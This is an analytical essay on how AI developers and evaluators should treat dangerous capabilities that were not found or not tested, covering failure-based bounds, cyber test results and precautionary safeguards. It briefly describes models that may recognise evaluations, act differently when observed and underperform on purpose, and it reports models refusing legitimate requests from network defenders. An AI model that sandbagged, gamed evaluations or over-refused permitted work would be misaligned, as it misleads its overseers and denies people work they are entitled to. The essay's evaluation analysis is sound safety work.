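An AI risk rating can depend heavily on what a model is thought unable to do. Between February and August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the new rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards or in the training meant to give its models the right aims.

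They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove passages from it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing their text.

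The agreement rests mostly on what the models could not do, so a missed capability would weaken the evidence that the reviewers trusted most. Anthropic's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes. Both Anthropic and METR judged how much the tests could have missed, rather than treating untested capabilities as absent, and METR was more doubtful than Anthropic.

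### Where the parallel with chemicals is weak

EPA had no written rule for what an untested chemical should add to a total, whereas in Europe, at least, there are written rules for AI developers to look beyond their lists. The EU code calls for a structured search for further systemic risks, drawing on incidents and on what companies know of similar models, and for open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behavior. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin, partly because its evaluators may not have brought out everything the model can do. A clean test result is therefore not supposed to count as proof. How well this works depends on the companies, which carry out the search and choose the margin.

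Developers also sometimes change a risk rating when they discover a gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. After noticing this, Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. Here the gap was in a safeguard rather than a capability, and the company had relied on the missing protection for eleven months.

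Broad tests are a stronger reason to doubt the parallel. A model that cannot keep a long project on track is unlikely to manage any dangerous task that takes weeks of coordinated work, including tasks that nobody has listed. An ordinary poisoning test similarly puts an upper limit on how potent a carcinogen a chemical could be, even if the chemical hasn't been tested for cancer. This is probably why METR could agree with Anthropic despite doubting the evidence on alignment. The argument gets weaker as models approach top scores on general tests, and it never covered dangerous acts that take only a moment, such as giving someone a crucial piece of advice.

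### How capabilities differ from chemicals

Researchers can count chemicals. EPA could work out what share of industrial chemicals federal agencies had assessed because each one has an entry in an inventory. Capabilities have no inventory, and people can divide them up as they like. Suppose that a developer lists four dangerous capabilities and tests for three, or 75 percent. If it splits the fourth into seven narrower ones, it has tested for

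3 ÷ 10 = 30 percent

without changing a single test. The share of questions that Prandi and colleagues found for each category likewise depends on how the EU code divides the subject. A low figure can show that an important category is missing, but it does not measure how much of the danger remains untested. Nobody can draw a random sample of capabilities either, as a researcher could in principle draw chemicals from the inventory.

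Assessors can learn little about a chemical from a rat study of an unrelated one, but they can learn more about an untested AI capability from tests of other capabilities, because capabilities overlap. A model that gets better at programming, for example, usually gets better at hacking too, even if nobody trained it to hack. This overlap also means that training for a harmless purpose can add a dangerous capability that nobody was looking for.

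A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, which toxicologists never have to allow for with chemicals. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes. A good result may therefore show only how a model acts when observed. That would weaken evidence about its aims and, if it deliberately underperforms, about its capabilities.

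Finally, capability evaluations go out of date faster than toxicity studies. The rat study that CDC used to set the safe level of MCHM in Charleston's water was 24 years old, but it still applied because the chemical had not changed. An evaluation of an AI model can be out of date within months if someone gives the model better tools, even when the model itself has not changed.

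## What to assume about an AI capability that was not found or not tested

When a model fails a test, an assessor learns only that it failed that task under those conditions. The assessor may still have to judge whether the model would succeed with more tries or better tools, or at a related task that nobody has tested. AI developers now state some of their assumptions openly, though mostly for capabilities they have tested with unclear results.

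### What a failed test supports

A model that completes a task can do it, but a failure may only mean that testers didn't bring out the ability. Evaluations therefore give a lower bound on capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that more thorough testing can't establish an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out a model's best performance.

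Repeated failures do set an upper bound of a narrower kind. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce such a run 5 percent of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

and this is the 95 percent upper bound on the model's success rate. The same formula gave the ceiling of 5.8 percent for the 50 rats without tumors. The last column below shows how often a tester would see nothing but failures if the true success rate were 1 percent.

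| Tries, all failures | 95% upper bound on success rate | Chance of missing a 1% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% |

If an AI succeeds at a task 1 percent of the time, a tester who stops after ten tries will probably see no successes, but someone who makes 500 tries has a more than 99 percent chance of at least one. Whether anyone can make 500 tries depends on the task. A failed break-in may alert the target, while someone whose program doesn't work loses only computing time.

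The formula assumes that the tries are independent, with the same chance of success each time. If a model fails because it lacks a tool, it will fail a hundred times for the same reason, and the 3 percent bound will be correct only for models without that tool. The bound also covers only one task, attempted with one set of tools, prompts and computing limits, and doesn't carry over to similar tasks. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, a model that answers 60 percent of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real attacks aren't drawn from it.

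Toxicologists have an advantage over AI evaluators because they give rats far more of a chemical than people normally encounter, so a clean result comes from conditions harsher than ordinary life. AI evaluators may instead allow a model less time and computing power than a determined user would pay for.

### How much the set-up can change the result

In one security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of a common type of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and Barnett and Thiergart report that it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent when allowed several attempts. A developer with an alarm level of 10 percent would have cleared the model based on the first result.

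The gains are just as large for ordinary office work. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested six models as assistants in simulated workplaces. In one common agent program, without added instructions or supporting software, all six completed between 0 and 8 percent of their tasks. Either of two kinds of added support raised the more capable models' success rates to between 55 and 60 percent. The bare agents took unsafe actions in at most 4 percent of the safety tests, but this low rate is not reassuring because they could hardly do anything.

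Test results also depend on how much computing a model is allowed to use. *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), let models use more and more tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Models solved about 8 percent of the institute's narrow hacking tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. The institute also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models in the study, the estimated horizon on these tasks rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the token limit increased from 2.5 million to 50 million.

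A token limit is most likely to understate a model's ability on the longest tasks, because they need the most tokens. These also tend to be the tasks that worry people most. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed the institute's simulated attack on a small company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours.

More computing does not always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model in the AISI study stopped improving within its usual budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger budget brought one model only negligible gains on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Extra computing seems to help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) cautions that when a score stays flat, the test's own rules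 may have kept the model from using the extra computing well, and it recommends publishing performance across a range of budgets instead of a single score.

A curve that has stopped rising is better evidence of a limit than a single failure is, but it applies only to the tools used, and somebody may build better ones.

### The UK's hardest network test

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, without human help. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, these were the results:

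| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes out of twelve give a lower bound by the same reasoning as before:

0.05^(1/12) ≈ 78 percent

so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is very likely at least 78 percent.

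The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The test conditions favored the models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the institute had switched off the safeguards that make them refuse to help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The scores therefore do not show how often a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company. Switching off the safeguards was still the right choice for measuring capability, because testers learn little about whether a model could succeed if it refuses to try.

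GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were accurate evidence about that model, but anyone who concluded from them that no AI could breach hardened networks, or that the next model would also fail, would have been wrong. Cost also matters, because at $168 a run, ten runs cost $1,680 and 500 cost $84,000, which is a lot for a routine evaluation but affordable for a government or a large criminal group.

### Safeguards applied because nobody could rule a capability out

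Developers have sometimes acted as though a model had a dangerous capability when they could not tell from testing whether it did. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards to keep it from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not determined that the model crossed its capability threshold, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. In one trial, plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high when people wrote them with the model as when they had only the internet.

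Anthropic tightened security around the model and added filters that check conversations for dangerous requests. In its earlier tests on another model, a previous version of these filters increased computing by 23.7 percent and caused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests to be refused. Anthropic also kept the option of removing the new safeguards if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

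OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could use a browser and other tools. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, the company's threshold for "High" capability. It treated the agent as High anyway and added continuous monitoring for dangerous biology requests. Biologists with legitimate questions bear part of the burden, because some of their questions resemble an attacker's.

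The precaution was more disruptive in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra, then unreleased, had performed so well in early tests that the company couldn't rule out its "Critical" level for hacking. Roughly, a model at this level can attack well-defended systems from start to finish without human help. OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra the night before the announcement, while it was still testing. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored it during training and evaluation, and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new security rules.

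OpenAI also delayed Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The article reports that AI models were already refusing requests from many people who defend computer networks. Caution was therefore hindering the people most able to reduce the danger, and OpenAI responded by giving vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions.

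By the time it was ready to release Astra, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5 percent of disallowed hacking requests in tests built to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That cut the share of requests that got through by a factor of nearly five. In December, less than four months after OpenAI took the precaution, the UK result supported the Critical rating, so the precaution was justified in this case.

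One success doesn't show that the rule is well set. A developer that assumed the worst every time would also have been right about Astra, but would have burdened users of many harmless models. In practice, "cannot rule out" means that results have come uncomfortably close to a threshold. If it meant a mathematical upper bound above zero, no developer could ever rule anything out. In all three cases the developer had tested for the capability and found the evidence inconclusive, so this kind of precaution gives no protection against a capability that nobody has a test for.

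### Predicting results on tasks nobody has run

The nearest counterpart of read-across is predicting how a model would do on an untested task from its results on tested ones. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimated the detailed mathematical abilities of 41 models from one benchmark, then predicted which questions each would answer correctly on another. It measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a question the model got right ranks above one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1, and the average AUCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.86.

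An AUC of 0.77 is useful but modest. If the predicted scores for the two kinds of question follow bell curves of equal width, it corresponds to a test that catches about 70 percent of the questions a model can answer and correctly clears 70 percent of those it can't. The invented short-term test for chemical C had the same accuracy. Suppose that an assessor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model can do some dangerous task, and a prediction this accurate comes back negative. The chance that the model can do it is then

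(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 10 percent

and a positive prediction would have raised it to about 37 percent. Either way the prediction is worth having, and either way it leaves real doubt.

These were predictions from one set of mathematics questions to another, and a dangerous capability may be much further from the nearest test. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested how well models predicted different facts from the same collection of data without solved examples. Performance varied widely even within one subject. In many collections, it was worse than chance on some facts and above 0.9 on others. The paper concluded that a model's results on some tasks in a field give "little confidence" about its results on the rest. Different models tended to get similar results on the same task, even after allowing for its difficulty. If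 that holds for dangerous tasks, another model's result on an untested task could be a better guide than the model's own results on different tasks.

An assessor can make a rough forecast of a model's score without building a test. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) describes prompts that ask an AI forecaster to predict the score from a written description of the task and set-up. The forecaster gives a point estimate between 0 and 100, its reasons, and a level of confidence ranging from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". An assessor could collect such forecasts before running tests, then compare them with the results to learn how far to trust forecasts for untested tasks.

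Predictions of a model's capability are least reliable when the model is stronger than any before it, which is when developers need them most. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested several ways to estimate a new model's capability from records of its work on benchmarks that had become too easy. Errors grew as the new model's lead over the strongest comparison model increased, except with a method in which judges compared two models' work side by side. This exception is encouraging because a model's working on an easy test can still show how capable it is, even when it gets the top score.

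Partial success also gives some warning. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the UK's small-network attack. AISI reported that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. If its true success rate was 30 percent, three attempts would all have failed 34 percent of the time, but a tester who counted steps would still have seen how close it came.

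Assessors who look only at the hardest level of a test can also miss a large difference between two models that both score zero on it. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". In the category just below, the success rate rose from 17 percent for Sol to 39 percent for Astra, and in the easiest category it rose from 14 percent to 63 percent.

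### Why a base rate is hard to find

The 20 percent in the calculation above needs a basis. For a chemical, an assessor can start from the share of tested chemicals that cause cancer. There is no inventory of AI capabilities to sample from, as the previous section explained, and even a count of existing test results would be a poor guide.

People who write AI tests choose tasks that current models fail, because a test that every model passes is useless for comparing them. The share of tasks that models pass therefore reflects the test-writers' aims as much as the models' abilities. The National Toxicology Program's 52 percent was similarly affected by the choice of what to test, but AI results also go out of date much sooner. A base rate from early 2025 would have been zero for the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. A year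 later, the institute found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

When testers can make only a few attempts, their conclusion depends heavily on the base rate, meaning the chance before the test that the model had any ability to do the task. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts, and that if it can do the task at all, every success rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely before the test. The table shows how the conclusion changes with the base rate.

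| Chance of some ability before the test | Chance after ten failures | Chance of at least one success in 500 more tries |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 50% | 8% | 8% |
| 10% | 1% | 1% |

The ten failures are the same in every row. An assessor who is sure that the model has at least a little ability should still expect a persistent attacker to succeed, while one who initially gave that ability a 10 percent chance can be fairly unconcerned. Like the distribution that gives an untested chemical some chance of zero potency, this method has the weakness that its result depends mostly on the starting value. The result also depends on the assumption about success rates. If low rates are more common than high ones, ten failures are weaker evidence and the last two rows understate the danger.

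An average success rate can also mislead. In the middle row, the average after ten failures is about 0.7 percent per try. Treating that as the model's actual rate would give a 97 percent chance of at least one success in 500 tries, when the correct figure is 8 percent. The correct figure is much lower because the model probably has no ability at all, in which case more tries would not produce a success.

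### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

An assessor can also break a catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. Nuclear engineers developed this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, in the 1970s to work out how often a series of failures might damage a reactor. In 2025 researchers at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment adapted it for AI. In their version, assessors look for hazards in a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the outside world, trace how each could lead to harm, and record the reasons for every estimate.

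Suppose that an untested capability would let a model carry out some attack, and that people make 50 attempts a year to use it. Take 8.5 percent, the share of disallowed requests that Astra failed to refuse in OpenAI's tests, as the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards. The other values are invented. With a 10 percent chance that the capability is present and a 20 percent chance that the victim's defenses fail, the expected number of successful attacks is

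0.1 × 50 × 0.085 × 0.2 = 0.085 a year

or about one every 12 years. If the assessor treats the capability as absent, the first factor becomes zero, and so does the answer, however weak the safeguards are.

The result is an average of two very different situations. There will be no such attacks if the model lacks the capability, and 0.85 a year if it has it. Officials should see both numbers, for the reason that some members of the 1994 committee gave when they objected to giving a single figure. The calculation also shows which uncertainty matters most. If the developer accepts no more than 0.05 attacks a year, the chance that the capability is present has to be below

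0.05 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 6 percent

and the developer can ask whether any evidence it has, or could afford to collect, would bring the chance that low.

Nuclear engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, but AI assessors have few comparable records, so most of the values are expert judgments. Multiplying the values also assumes that they are independent, and here they probably aren't. Attackers look for the weakest defense, and one skilled enough to get past the safeguards is more likely than average to get past the victim's defenses as well. If the 8.5 percent of attempts that got through had a 60 percent chance of beating the victim's defenses, the expected number would triple.

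The method is more useful for finding a missing assumption than for producing a trustworthy total, because nobody can do the multiplication until every factor has a value.

### The objection that the list is endless

Anyone can invent another dangerous capability. If developers had to assume that a model had every capability nobody had disproved, they could never release anything. Barnett and Thiergart's earlier proposal, to halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions, is open to this objection, and so is a fixed probability for each untested item. Suppose that a developer gives each of 100 imagined capabilities a 1 percent chance of being present. If the chances are independent, the chance that the model has at least one is

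1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

and if somebody splits each item into ten narrower ones, with the same 1 percent for each, the result is above 99.99 percent. Nothing about the model has changed. The surrogate values for river pollution ran into similar trouble.

The calculation is a good reason not to assign the same figure to every item on a list, but it doesn't justify assigning zero. An assessor can give a single probability, say 5 percent, to everything outside the list and divide it among narrower items as people think of them. Splitting an item then leaves the total unchanged. The 5 percent would be a judgment, but people could dispute it and revise it after an incident.

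The objection also takes for granted that the only response to a possible danger is to halt. OpenAI's response to Astra was to tighten security, delay the release and add safeguards, and it released the model later. How much caution is worthwhile depends on its price and on how bad the harm would be, which suggests ranking capabilities by severity. Suppose that a set of safeguards costs $50 million and would prevent the whole loss. It is worth having if the chance of the loss exceeds

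- 0.5 percent for a loss of $10 billion
- 5 percent for a loss of $1 billion
- 50 percent for a loss of $100 million

so a developer can leave most of the endless list alone without claiming that the model lacks those capabilities. The ranking works only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and it can underrate a small harm that a model repeats for millions of users.

General capability can shorten the list further, because it limits the length of the projects a model can complete. Suppose a dangerous project would take a skilled person 1,000 hours. A model with a 14-hour horizon, as in AISI's study of computing budgets, would need that horizon to grow about 70-fold, or slightly more than six doublings. At AISI's earlier estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, this would take about 29 months. But that estimate used small token budgets, and with large ones AISI found a pace roughly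 60 percent faster, which would shorten the time to about 18 months.

A bound like this therefore needs an expiry date. It also needs to come from tests with a large token budget, because the same models seemed to have a horizon of only 2 hours when they could use fewer tokens. The bound is also based on an 80 percent success rate, while an attacker might be satisfied with one success in a hundred. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model may pick up a missing skill from material it reads during a task, so a weakness in one step doesn't guarantee that it will fail the whole task.

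For some capabilities, a developer will have neither a test nor a sensible bound. It can then say so without giving a number. This avoids false precision and may be the only honest option for a danger unlike anything people have seen. But if safeguards depend only on test results, the statement will have no more effect than the footnote about the third chemical in the well water.

A missing test has to affect a decision. Developers already apply safeguards when a test for a severe capability is inconclusive. They could do the same when no test exists, unless the model's general capability is too low for the danger to be plausible. Limiting this rule to severe capabilities would keep the number of cases manageable. Developers would also have a reason to build the missing test, since a convincing negative result could allow them to remove the extra safeguards.
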